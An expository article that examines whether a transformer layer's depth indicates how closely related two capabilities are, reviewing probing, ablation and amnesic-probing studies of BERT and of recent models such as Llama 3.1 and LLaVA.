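# Layer depth as a proxy for functional proximity in transformers

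## What it would take for depth to indicate related function

A transformer is the type of neural network used in nearly all current large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes those lists through a fixed stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). The layers share one design, but training gives each its own weights, so they do different things. Researchers have spent years working out which layer does what, and they have come to speak of "syntactic layers" and "semantic layers", as if a layer's depth hinted at the kind of work it does.

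A capability here means what a model can do on a defined task, such as making a verb agree with its subject or naming the capital of a country. Two capabilities are functionally close to the degree that they rely on the same or interacting computations. Using depth as a proxy for functional closeness assumes that a researcher who knows only that two tasks both depend on layer 12 has learned something about how the tasks relate. That assumption isn't obviously true, and the architecture gives reasons to accept it and reasons to doubt it.

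### Layers and the residual stream

Each layer consists of an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, each selecting some tokens and copying information from them to others. The MLP block then processes each token separately. It contains thousands of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function, and adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the block's output.

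Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described what connects these blocks as a *residual stream*, a running vector for each token to which every block adds its output. If $e$ is the token's starting vector, the stream after layer $\ell$ (counting from 0) is

$$x_\ell = e + \sum_{i=0}^{\ell} (\text{attn}_i + \text{mlp}_i).$$

Researchers say a block "reads" from the stream when it takes the current sum as input, and "writes" to the stream when it adds its output to that sum. After the last layer, an output step turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

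Saying where in a transformer a computation happens requires a coordinate, and a neuron's number can't serve as one because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Apart from a constant, the output of an MLP block is $\sum_j v_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$, with one term per neuron. Swapping neuron 5 with neuron 900, along with their weights and biases, only reorders the terms, so the sum and the model's behavior stay the same. *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) credits this observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) points out that each layer's neurons in a transformer can be reordered independently of every other layer's, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) writes out the same argument for the attention heads within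 a layer.

Because neuron numbering is arbitrary, neurons 5 and 6 are not neighbours in any useful sense. A method that outputs a list of neuron numbers depends on that numbering, a problem that *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) raises for work on "knowledge neurons". Within one trained model, a researcher can still ask whether two tasks use the *same* neuron, but not whether they use nearby ones.

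*Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) lists the rearrangements that leave a transformer language model's behaviour unchanged. They act on the vocabulary, the coordinates of the residual stream, and the heads and neurons inside each layer, but none swaps one layer for another. Layer 10 computes from a sum that already includes the output of layers 0 to 9, so its number, unlike the index of a head or neuron, reflects its place in the computation. This makes depth the natural candidate for a coordinate along which nearness might be meaningful.

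### What the order of steps leaves open

A layer's number records its place in the order of computation. A computation can run only once its inputs are in the residual stream, and it has to finish before a later computation needs the result. In a model with $L$ layers, counting from 0 and with one step per layer, a step that needs a chain of at least $p$ steps before it and at least $q$ steps after it can sit anywhere from layer $p$ to layer $L - 1 - q$.

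In a deliberately simplified account, a model names a country's capital in three steps: it assembles the country's name from its tokens, looks up the capital, and carries the result to the position where it must produce the next word. The lookup has one step before it and one after it ($p = q = 1$), so in a 40-layer model it can sit at any layer from 1 to 38. (In most models the window is slightly wider, because an MLP block can use what the attention block in the same layer has just written.) Naming a country's currency involves the same order of steps, so its lookup has the same window, but this doesn't require the two lookups to be at the same layer.

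In transformers compiled from programs, the order of operations more or less determines their depth. *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to what attention and MLP blocks can do, and showed how to work out from a program the minimum number of layers a transformer needs to run it. *Tracr* (2023) is a compiler that turns such programs into transformer weights. It places each operation by computing the longest path from the input to that operation, then applies further rules to merge blocks that can run in parallel. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains that the aim is the smallest possible model.

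Even under Tracr's rule, depth tracks only how many steps came before, so two unrelated operations can land in the same layer if they have the same number of steps before them. Ordinary training has no such rule. It adjusts weights to improve the output, so a step that could run in any of several layers can end up in any one of them or be spread across several.

The residual stream further weakens the link between closeness in depth and related function. A block's output stays in the stream unless a later block removes it, and Elhage and colleagues show that multiplying one layer's output weights by another's input weights gives a "virtual weight" that connects the two directly, however many layers lie between them. Layer 30 can therefore use what layer 3 wrote, so computations far apart in depth can still interact closely. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and can write to separate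 parts of the stream, in which case they don't interact even though they share a depth.

However, limited space in the residual stream might lead training to place some steps close to where their results are used. A single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension could have written to the stream. A result computed many layers before it is used takes up space in every layer between. This pressure is mild at best. The architecture guarantees only that related tasks will share a depth to the extent that they share an order of steps, and then only within a window of layers.

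### Two claims, and a baseline

Saying that depth is a proxy for function combines two claims, that related capabilities lie at similar depths and that computations at similar depths are related. Either can hold without the other. For example, if each layer served a single family of tasks but each family's layers were scattered through the stack, tasks at the same layer would always be related, but related tasks would often be many layers apart.

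The opposite failure is more worrying because it looks like success. Suppose 100 tasks, in ten families of ten, all depend most on the same few layers in the middle of the model. Every pair of related tasks then lies at a similar depth, so the first claim is true. But the chance that two tasks at similar depths belong to the same family is 9 in 99, about 9%, the same as for two tasks picked at random, so depth gives no information about which tasks are related.

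A useful proxy therefore has to beat the baseline in which everything peaks in the middle. Bayes' theorem gives a tidy way to put this:

$$\frac{P(\text{near} \mid \text{related})}{P(\text{near})} = \frac{P(\text{related} \mid \text{near})}{P(\text{related})}.$$

The two claims beat chance by the same factor, or both fail to, but one can be much more useful than the other. If, with the same ten families, 60% of related pairs lie within a couple of layers of each other, against 30% of all pairs, the factor is 2, which would be a real finding. Yet a task chosen because it sits near another would be related to it only 18% of the time, so inferring relatedness from depth would be wrong in more than four cases out of five. Studies that report only the left-hand side, or only its numerator, can make depth look much more informative than it is.

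There are reasons to expect something like the middle-heavy baseline. *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, conjectures that a transformer's first layers capture simple relations such as attention to the next or previous token, and that the last layers mostly hold information specific to the training task. That would leave the middle layers for almost everything else. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) tested how well classifiers could detect four relations between words, such as synonymy and antonymy, at each layer of three models. The average depth of the signal was near the halfway point for every relation in every model, and the best layers followed no consistent order across relations.

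### Summarising a profile in one number

"Average depth" needs a definition, and the definition turns out to matter. A *depth profile* is a score for every layer saying how much that layer matters to, or reveals about, one capability. Its *peak* is the layer with the highest score. Its *centre of mass* is the average layer index weighted by the scores, which Diera and Scherp compute as

$$\text{CoM} = \frac{\sum_l (l \times a_l)}{\sum_l a_l}.$$

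Both sums run over all layers, and $a_l$ is layer $l$'s score, in their case a classifier's accuracy. Dividing by the index of the last layer, $L-1$, gives a relative depth between 0 and 1, which lets us compare a 6-layer model with a 32-layer one.

In a model with five layers, numbered 0 to 4, a classifier might reach accuracies of 0.80, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80 on one task. The accuracies sum to 4.30 and their sum weighted by layer number is 8.60, so the centre of mass is 2.00, the middle layer. On a second task, the accuracies are 0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95, rising until layer 3 and then staying level. The centre of mass is 9.25 / 4.20, or 2.20, only 0.20 layers from the first even though the two curves have quite different shapes.

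Raw accuracies include the score expected from chance, which pulls a task's centre towards the middle layer. An accuracy of 0.60 at layer 0 gives that layer a lot of weight, even if random guessing would score 0.50. This constant part of the profile is centred exactly on the middle layer, so it shifts the overall centre in that direction. Subtracting 0.50 from every score moves the second task's centre to 2.50 and leaves the first task's at 2.00. So when centres computed from raw accuracies all cluster near a relative depth of 0.5, the clustering is partly due to the calculation and isn't strong evidence that the model computes everything halfway up.

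Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, ordered language tasks by depth using a related "center of gravity", calculated from learned layer weights that sum to 1 instead of from accuracies. This removes the accuracy floor, but nearly uniform weights still put the center near the middle.

A centre of mass can also mislead when the scores have no floor. If ablating layers one at a time gives one task an importance profile of (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and another (0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5), both have their centre at layer 2, even though the tasks have no layer in common. Peaks can make similar profiles look different, because tiny differences decide where the peak falls on a flat-topped curve. Comparing whole profiles avoids both problems. Counting shared components, as a later comparison of 46 tasks does neuron by neuron, is a still more direct measure of functional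 proximity.

### Four grounds for saying that a layer does something

The scores in a profile can come from very different experiments, and "layer 12 handles number agreement" means something different in each case.

Saying that a property is found at a layer often means that it can be *decoded* there. For example, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier, to predict from the residual stream at layer 12 whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in a form that a simple classifier can pick up, but this doesn't show whether the model uses it. As Tenney and colleagues write, "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used". Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) also warn in *A Primer in BERTology*, a survey of work on the language model BERT, that a more powerful probe recovers more, making it unclear how much of the work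 the original model did. Since information persists in the stream, a property written at layer 5 may remain decodable at layer 20, so the layer where probe accuracy first rises can be more informative than the layer where it peaks.

Saying that a layer has the answer sometimes means that the answer can be read there as a word. The logit lens tests this by applying the model's own output step to an intermediate layer and checking which word the model would predict if it stopped there. This needs no trained classifier, but it detects an answer only once the answer is in a form the output step can use, so it may miss the earlier computation that produced the answer.

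Saying that a layer performs a function may mean that the layer is *necessary*, so that the model fails at the task when the layer is removed or scrambled. Evidence of this kind concerns what the model uses. But every later layer computes from the altered residual stream, so the earliest layers tend to look necessary for everything. And if another layer can take over the function, the layer that normally performs it will look unnecessary.

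Finally, a set of components may be *sufficient* for a task. To test this, a researcher keeps a small subgraph of the model, called a circuit, replaces all other activations with ones from a corrupted input, and checks whether the model still performs the task. Even if it does, other sets may also be sufficient. A claim that a component is necessary or sufficient must also specify for what outcome. Diera and Scherp test both properties by deleting and injecting features inside a model, but they measure the effect on their probe's output and explicitly make no claim about the words the model then predicts.

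These four kinds of evidence can point to different layers for the same capability. In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a country's identity might be decodable from layer 2, its capital might be the top logit lens prediction from layer 25, ablation might do the most damage at layer 0, and a sufficient circuit might have components at layers 4, 15 and 22. An argument that starts with one kind of evidence and ends with another needs something to connect them, and often that connection is a layer number.

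### Layer 22 of 40

*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) provides a good example of the inference in use. The team tested whether a damaged model makes mistakes like those of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Their main model, LLaVA 1.6, answers questions about images and has a language transformer with 40 layers, numbered 0 to 39. They added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time, at ten noise levels and for ten fractions of the layer's units, and repeated everything with 50 random seeds. The damaged model then tried to name the 175 pictures in a standard clinical test, making about 37 million attempts in all. For each damaged layer, the team compared which pictures the model and 88 patients tended to name correctly. The rank correlation was highest for damage at layer 22, averaging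 0.51 over the seeds.

The paper calls layer 22 a semantic processing layer and takes the peak there as a sign that the model and the patients share a stage at which words compete by meaning. The label rests partly on the type of error that corresponds to the patients' errors and partly on depth. The paper argues that earlier probing studies found semantic information in middle or middle-to-late layers, and layer 22 is 55% of the way up. But the experiment tests the effects of damage, whereas the probing studies decoded information, mostly from BERT, a different model that never sees an image. The paper connects the two through relative depth.

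The earlier work doesn't support that step very well. Tenney and colleagues found semantic tasks higher up than syntactic ones on average, but they report that semantic information is "generally spread across the entire network", while syntax is easier to localise. Yang and colleagues also cite John Hewitt and Christopher Manning, who built their 2019 probe to recover syntax trees. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) reports that this probe performed best in the middle layers. Rogers and colleagues, a third source for the label, describe syntax as most prominent in BERT's middle layers and give layers 14 to 19 of the 24 in BERT-large as the best for Hewitt and Manning's probe. As a fraction of total depth, that range starts almost exactly where layer 22 sits in LLaVA. This literature therefore gives at least as much reason to call layer 22 syntactic as to call it semantic.

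The study's results also complicate the label. When Yang and colleagues break the correlation down by type of error, semantic errors ("dog" for "cat") correlate most strongly with the patients' when layer 35 is damaged. The peak at layer 22 is for the overall rate of correct answers. In the layer-by-layer table, that correlation is 0.528 at layer 22 and stays between 0.485 and 0.528 from layer 20 to layer 30. With Pearson correlation instead of rank correlation, the peak moves to layer 26. The centre of mass of the rank correlations is 22.4, compared with 19.5 for a flat profile, so the curve leans only slightly towards the later half.

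The peak in the middle layers may also have a more mundane explanation, which the paper's supplement comes close to giving. Noise in the first few layers disrupts all the later ones, and the model gives no response in roughly 55% of attempts and a correct name in only about 25%. Noise in the last layer leaves about 80% of names correct. Damage in between has an intermediate effect, so it leaves the most room for hard pictures to fail while easy ones survive, and the correlation with human difficulty depends on that difference. On this reading, the depth of the peak reflects how far damage spreads and has little to do with meaning.

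None of this affects the paper's main result, that the model's errors match the patients' for six categories of response but not for the two that the authors tie most closely to the sounds of words. That result doesn't depend on calling layer 22 semantic. The label needs more evidence, and the obvious way to get it is to repeat the layer-by-layer damage on a task that depends on grammar, such as subject-verb agreement, with human error rates for each item. If the match with people also peaked around layer 22 on that task, the peak in picture naming would be no reason to call the layer semantic.

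## Probing BERT: from parts of speech to coreference

Before neural networks became standard, software for analysing text usually worked in stages. It labelled each word as a noun, a verb and so on, parsed the grammar, picked out names, worked out who did what to whom, and finally linked expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "Marie Curie" and "she". Tenney and colleagues reported in 2019 that the transformer BERT represents parts of speech, parses, named entities, semantic roles and coreference at increasing depth, in the same order as those stages, although nobody had designed it to work that way. Much of the later discussion of syntactic and semantic layers stems from that finding.

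BERT, which Google released in 2018, is an encoder, so it reads a whole passage at once and each token's vector can reflect the words on both sides of it. It was trained mainly to predict masked words. Today's large language models mostly predict the next token from the preceding ones, so results about BERT don't automatically apply to them. BERT is still useful here because several teams studied the same question with different methods, and their answers differ in informative ways.

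### Two ways of giving a task a depth

Tenney and colleagues used a method called *edge probing*, which turns every task into labelling one stretch of text or a pair of them. Their conference poster uses the example "Pierre Vinken, 61 years old, will join the board". A named-entity probe receives the vectors for "Pierre Vinken" and should output "person". A semantic-role probe also receives the vectors for "join" and should label Vinken as the one who joins. BERT's own weights stay frozen, and the classifier has the same design for every task. In this literature, layer 0 means the word vectors that enter the model, and the transformer layers are numbered 1 to 12 in BERT-base and 1 to 24 in BERT-large.

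The *centre of gravity* comes from a probe that has access to all the layers at once. Training adjusts one number $a_\ell$ per layer along with the classifier, a softmax function turns these numbers into positive weights that sum to 1, and the classifier receives the weighted sum of the layers' vectors:

$$s = \text{softmax}(a), \qquad h = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell\, h_\ell, \qquad E_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, s_\ell.$$

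The last expression is the centre of gravity. If a task's probe gets most of the information it needs from layers 10 to 14, training should concentrate the weights on those layers. Because uniform weights also put the centre of gravity in the middle (at layer 12 in BERT-large), the poster also reports how far the weights are from uniform, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\sum_\ell s_\ell \log\big((L+1)\,s_\ell\big)$, which is zero for uniform weights and grows as they concentrate.

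The *expected layer* comes from a series of probes. One has access only to layer 0, the next to layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the full stack. Adding layer $\ell$ improves the score by some amount $\Delta_\ell$, and the expected layer is the average layer number weighted by those improvements:

$$\Delta_\ell = \text{Score}(P_\ell) - \text{Score}(P_{\ell-1}), \qquad E_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}.$$

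In a made-up four-layer model, the scores might be 80 with layer 0 alone, then 86, 89, 90 and 90 as layers 1 to 4 are added. The gains are 6, 3, 1 and 0, so the expected layer is (1×6 + 2×3 + 3×1 + 4×0) / 10 = 1.5. The calculation excludes the 80 points available from the word vectors, so it locates only the part of a task that needs context. That part may be small for part-of-speech tagging, since most words have one usual tag.

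The expected layer and the centre of gravity need not match. Suppose the part of speech becomes clear at layer 3 and stays in the residual stream until layer 20. The expected layer is then 3, because later layers add nothing new for the series of probes to use. The mixing weights can fall anywhere between layers 3 and 20, and if they spread evenly, the centre of gravity is 11.5. So the expected layer is a better guide to where information arrives, and the centre of gravity to where it is available. It makes sense to compare the order of tasks under the two measures, but not the values themselves.

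Dividing by the total gain also hides its size. In a Dutch replication discussed below, accuracy ranged from 0.979 to 0.991 on named entities and from 0.630 to 0.729 on coreference. The expected layer could be reported to two decimal places for both tasks, but the figure for named entities would be based on about an eighth as much improvement.

### From an order to neighbours

The first half of the proxy claim, that related tasks lie close together, does not follow from the order of tasks alone, but the five stages allow a rough test. Tagging and parsing count as syntactic here and the other three tasks as semantic, although named entities are a debatable case. Two tasks count as near if they are adjacent in the order. Three of the four related pairs are near, compared with four of all ten pairs. Nearness is thus 1.9 times as common among related pairs as among all pairs, which is the kind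 of factor a useful proxy needs.

But a random shuffle of the five tasks would also keep the two groups apart, and so give the same factor, in 24 of the 120 orders, or one time in five. The exact sequence is much less likely to arise by chance and is the more impressive part of the result, though it supports a different claim, that BERT's layers follow something like the traditional order of steps. Parsing falls between tagging and named entities, and the order doesn't show that it is closer to tagging, the other syntactic task.

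The proxy depends on how many layers separate two tasks, and some of these gaps are tiny. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) computed expected layers in BERT-base for seven tasks from the 2019 study: parsing into phrases, parsing into word-to-word dependencies, named entities, semantic roles, coreference, the relation between two nouns, and semantic proto-roles (properties of a participant, such as whether it acted on purpose). They confirmed the 2019 measurements but disputed their interpretation. Their figures imply an original gap of only about 0.02 layers between one pair of tasks and about 0.85 between another.

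Slobodkin and colleagues proposed a rival explanation based on *context length*, the distance between the first and last token that a prediction involves. A named entity is usually a few words long, while a pronoun can be far from the name it refers to. If BERT needs more layers to connect distant words, coreference will appear in deep layers whether or not its connection to meaning plays a part. When they raised the maximum length of the examples, the expected layers of coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations all rose.

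Differences in example length can even reverse the order of two tasks, as dependencies and named entities show. Dependencies had the lower expected layer in every range of lengths compared. But when dependency examples spanning nine or more tokens were compared with named-entity examples spanning three to five, dependencies had the higher one. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the expected layer for dependencies is 3 on short examples and 5 on long ones, and for named entities it is 4 and 6, then dependencies are lower at both lengths. But if 90% of the dependency examples are long and 90% of the named-entity examples are short, dependencies have the higher average, 4.8 compared with 4.2.

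A fairer comparison imposes one task's mix of lengths on both. With $c$ for the range of context lengths and $t_1$ and $t_2$ for the tasks, the difference becomes

$$\sum_c \big(E_\Delta[\ell \mid c, t_2] - E_\Delta[\ell \mid c, t_1]\big)\, P(c \mid t_1).$$

This correction changed the 0.02-layer gap by 1.24 layers and shrank the 0.85-layer gap by 86%. It also reversed the order of some other pairs of tasks. Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks by freely choosing the mix of lengths for each task.

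Varying the context lengths could produce only about 4% of the 5,040 possible rankings of the seven tasks, so part of the order holds regardless of length. Slobodkin and colleagues treat context length as a mediator, a step by which the choice of task affects depth, rather than simply a nuisance to remove. Coreference, for example, does involve longer distances than identifying people's names. But when depth reflects distance, it groups tasks by how far apart the relevant words are, and two tasks can share that without sharing any other computation. This limits depth as a proxy for functional proximity.

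### One task, several depths

The pipeline order is an average over many sentences, and not every sentence follows it. On their poster, Tenney and colleagues trace "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits" layer by layer. The probes' label for "toronto" changes from a place to an organisation, here a sports team, between layers 3 and 7. But the probes already identify Toronto as the thing the verb acts on by layer 2 or 3, so the semantic role comes before the entity type. Another sentence, about an organisation called "China Today", does follow the pipeline order. Its grammatical tag changes at layers 3 to 5, its entity type at layers 4 and 5, and its semantic role at layers 6 to 9. The team concluded that BERT often revises low-level decisions in light of higher-level information.

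De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, repeated the probing on Dutch text with two 12-layer models: BERTje, trained only on Dutch, and multilingual BERT, trained on Wikipedia articles in 104 languages. They probed part-of-speech tagging, dependency parsing, named entities and coreference, and found roughly the same pipeline in both models.

The mixing weights give some support to using depth as a coordinate. The classifier isn't given the order of the layers, yet the weights mostly form smooth curves when sorted by depth. So neighbouring layers do offer similar information about a task, as expected if each adds a little to a running sum. The curves for tagging and parsing also barely changed when the team switched to a second dataset with text from other genres.

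The location of the peaks is less encouraging. The weights generally rise to a maximum between layers 5 and 9 and then fall, even for part-of-speech tagging, which is supposed to belong to the lowest layers. This is close to the baseline in which every task peaks in the middle. The tasks differ, but their weights follow a similar pattern across layers. Every task peaked earlier in multilingual BERT than in BERTje, so the same task on the same text can peak at different depths in models of the same size.

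De Vries and colleagues then examined part-of-speech tagging in more detail. They trained a separate probe on each of the 13 sets of vectors (layers 0 to 12) in each model. All 26 probes correctly tagged the same 85% of the test words, so the team concentrated on the 1,720 words that at least one probe got wrong. Accuracy on closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns, which rarely gain new members, improved over about six layers and then mostly stayed level. Among the open classes, the probes recognised nouns early, while accuracy on verbs kept improving for longer. Accuracy on adjectives and adverbs fell towards the top layers, where probes increasingly confused them with each other or with other tags.

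So the measured depth of part-of-speech tagging is an average over decisions with different profiles, and a test set with more verbs could shift it. The same is probably true of parsing or coreference. Aoyama and Schneider (2022), in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, reached a compatible result without training a probe, by looking at which words BERT predicts for a masked position at each layer. They found the same general separation of linguistic knowledge by layer, but the layers that held syntactic and semantic information depended on the category of the word.

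Recognising verbs and recognising nouns are very closely related capabilities, but they develop differently with depth. This makes it hard to choose which units to compare when using layer depth as a proxy for functional proximity.

### Why a probe can succeed on unused information

All these results except Aoyama and Schneider's come from classifiers trained on BERT's vectors, and such a classifier can do well for reasons that have little to do with BERT's own processing. The classifier may learn the task itself. A vector for "board" contains plenty of information about which word it stands for, so a classifier with enough capacity can memorise that "board" is usually a noun, even if BERT never computed anything like a noun category. The classifier may also rely on something correlated with the property, such as the word's position in the sentence. Or BERT may encode the property as a by-product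 of other processing but not use it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, cite work by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues showing that models encode linguistic properties they don't need for the task they were trained on.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced *control tasks* in 2019 to measure how much a probe can memorise. The researcher assigns each word an arbitrary label, the same one wherever the word appears, and trains the probe to predict it. BERT can't have computed a category that the researcher made up afterwards, so a good score shows what the probe can learn from word identity alone. Elazar and colleagues note that probes often score well on these tasks. Hewitt and Liang recommend probes with high *selectivity*, which do much better on the real task than on the control. We would learn less about BERT from a probe that scores 92% on part-of-speech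 tagging and 90% on arbitrary labels than from a simpler one that scores 88% and 55%.

*Description-length probes*, which Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed in 2020, measure how easy a property is to extract from a model's vectors. They count the bits needed to send the correct labels for a set of words to someone who already has the vectors. The message contains a probe that predicts the labels and the corrections for its mistakes, and a shorter message means the property is easier to extract. Suppose layer 5 needs a 200-bit probe and 150 bits of corrections, while layer 9 needs a 400-bit probe and 100 bits of corrections. Comparing accuracy alone would favor layer 9, but the property is easier to extract from layer 5, which needs 350 bits in total rather than 500.

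Both remedies matter for comparisons of depth, because some layers encode word identity more strongly than others. De Vries and colleagues expect it to be strongest in BERT's first and last layers, since the model takes words as input and must predict words as output. A probe that relies on word identity will therefore make those layers look better than they are. But with either remedy, researchers still can't tell whether BERT uses the property.

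Syntactic and semantic tasks are also hard to separate. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* urges caution about concluding from a successful syntactic probe that a model has syntactic knowledge, and calls for future probing work to separate syntax from semantics. If a parser-like probe can exploit the meanings of words (people eat apples and not the reverse), a comparison between "syntactic" and "semantic" depths partly compares two mixtures of syntax and semantics.

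### Deleting a property instead of reading it

Elazar and colleagues' own proposal is to remove the property and see whether the model gets worse at its job. *Amnesic probing* starts by training a linear classifier to predict, say, part of speech from the vectors at some layer. The classifier relies on certain directions in the space of vectors, and the method deletes each vector's component along them. For a single direction $w$ of length 1, this means replacing $x$ with

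$$x' = x - (w \cdot x)\,w.$$

A new classifier may still detect the property along other directions, so the team repeats the procedure until no linear classifier does appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. They then put the altered vectors back into BERT and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

Deleting anything from a vector does some damage, so the team also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. They then gave the deleted labels back to the model and retrained its output step. If performance recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage. The table shows results for removal after the last layer of BERT-base, with the words visible to the model. Before any removal, the model predicts about 94% of these words correctly. All figures are percentages except the number of directions.

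| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 (13.2) | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.2 | 93.8 |
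| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes identify phrase boundaries with more than 80% accuracy, compared with about 59% from guessing, yet deleting this information slightly improves word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy has almost no relation to the effect of removal (the absolute rank correlation is about 0.09, though six points can't establish much). Part of speech clearly matters. When BERT has to infer a masked word from context, removing coarse part-of-speech information cuts accuracy on determiners from 82% to 17%, and in one example the prediction changes from "and" to "rotate".

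The evidence on dependencies is weaker than the paper suggests. BERT-base's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions does almost as much harm. When the words are masked, accuracy is 4.67% after either kind of removal. By the paper's own criterion, this is no evidence that BERT uses dependency labels in that case.

The most direct test of depth removes a property at one layer at a time and lets the remaining layers run. The property's importance at that layer is the drop in word-prediction accuracy beyond the drop caused by random removal. With visible words, named entities matter most at layer 11, where the extra loss is 31 percentage points, which fits the 2019 order fairly well. But coarse part of speech, the earliest task in that order, also matters most at layer 11, with an extra loss of 41 points, although a probe can read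 it with over 80% accuracy at every layer.

Later layers may repair some of the damage, which would make early layers look unimportant. After deleting part of speech from any of the first seven layers, Elazar and colleagues found that probes on the following layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy, compared with 17 to 46 points after deletion from later layers. The deletion removes only what a linear classifier can find, so BERT can rebuild the tag from what is left, given enough layers. But repair can't fully explain the peak at layer 11, because deletion after layer 12, when no layers remain to repair it, does only about 28 points more damage than random removal. The number of deleted directions can also differ between layers, and the team didn't control for this.

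Masking the word changes which layers matter most. Coarse part of speech now matters most around layer 3, with another peak at layer 12, and named entities matter most at layer 4. The start of a phrase matters most at layers 5 and 7, and the end of a phrase at layer 6. Probes can extract a masked word's part of speech accurately only towards the last layers, at the opposite end of the model from where it matters most. The paper warns against comparing the sizes of the effects between the masked and visible conditions, but the locations of the peaks are informative on their own.

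These results support the proxy in one case and contradict it in another. The start and end of a phrase are closely related properties, and their peaks are next to each other. But part of speech, which is usually classed as syntax along with phrase boundaries, peaks nearer to named entities, which are not, than to either phrase boundary when the word is masked. When the word is visible, part of speech and named entities peak in the same layer. The largest shift is within a single property, part of speech, whose most important layer moves from 11 to 3 when the word is masked, a distance of two-thirds of BERT-base's depth.

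## Probing recent models for related kinds of meaning

The tasks in the BERT studies differ in many ways besides their subject, including the distance between the relevant words. A cleaner test would use tasks that share a format and differ only in the kind of meaning involved. Diera and Scherp came close to this by studying four relations between pairs of words. Synonyms have the same meaning ("happy" and "joyful") and antonyms have opposite meanings ("happy" and "sad"). A hypernym is a more general term ("animal" for "dog") and a hyponym is a more specific one ("beagle" for "dog"), so hypernymy and hyponymy are the same relation in opposite directions. If related capabilities lie at similar depths, all four relations should be close together, with hypernymy and hyponymy the closest. The study has no unrelated task as a baseline, so closeness alone couldn't confirm the proxy, but clear gaps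 between the relations would count against it.

### Four relations between words

Diera and Scherp took 1,000 word pairs for each relation from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and added 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put each pair into three neutral sentences, such as "The word A relates to B", and trained a probe at every layer to choose among the five classes, so guessing would score about 20%. No word appears in both the training and the test pairs, which makes it harder for a probe to succeed by memorising words. They probed the output of the attention block, the output of the MLP block, and the residual stream after the whole layer. The table shows the percentage of test pairs the probe classified correctly, averaged over layers, with the best layer's score in brackets.

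| Relation | Pythia-70M (6 layers) | GPT-2 (12 layers) | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 65 (68) | 68 (73) | 91 (98) |
| Hyponymy | 55 (58) | 59 (64) | 80 (84) |
| Hypernymy | 50 (54) | 52 (56) | 66 (75) |
| Synonymy | 46 (49) | 50 (54) | 72 (74) |

In the residual stream, the centres of mass all fell near the middle and the peaks followed no consistent order. Hyponymy tended slightly toward later layers in the two smaller models, antonymy and hypernymy shifted slightly depending on the model, and synonymy had the least stable peak. Most of the peaks had wide confidence intervals. So the differences in depth between relations don't exceed the differences between models, and there is no sign that hypernymy and hyponymy are closer in depth to each other than to the other relations.

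Raw accuracies pull these centres towards the middle anyway, and the flatness of the curves leaves them little room to be anywhere else. Suppose a relation has mean accuracy $m$ and peak accuracy $p$. The centre of mass is highest if accuracy is zero in the lowest layers and $p$ in all the others, and lowest in the reverse case, so its relative depth has to satisfy, approximately,

$$\frac{m}{2p} \;\le\; \text{CoM} \;\le\; 1 - \frac{m}{2p}.$$

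This limits the centre to between 0.49 and 0.51 for synonymy in Llama, whatever the shape of the curve. The widest range in the table is 0.44 to 0.56, for hypernymy in Llama. A centre near 0.5 therefore shows only that a probe can read the relation about equally well at most layers.

The relations differ more clearly in accuracy than in depth. In Llama, mean accuracy is 25 points higher for antonymy than for hypernymy, which is about how much accuracy on antonymy improves from the smallest model to the largest. The paper reports the same order of difficulty in all three models, with synonymy hardest, but in Llama this holds only at the best layer, and by a single point. Llama's average accuracy across layers is lower for hypernymy than for synonymy.

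The choice of stream made less difference. The full residual stream usually gave the best results. The MLP output did slightly better than the attention output in Llama and mostly matched it in the smaller models.

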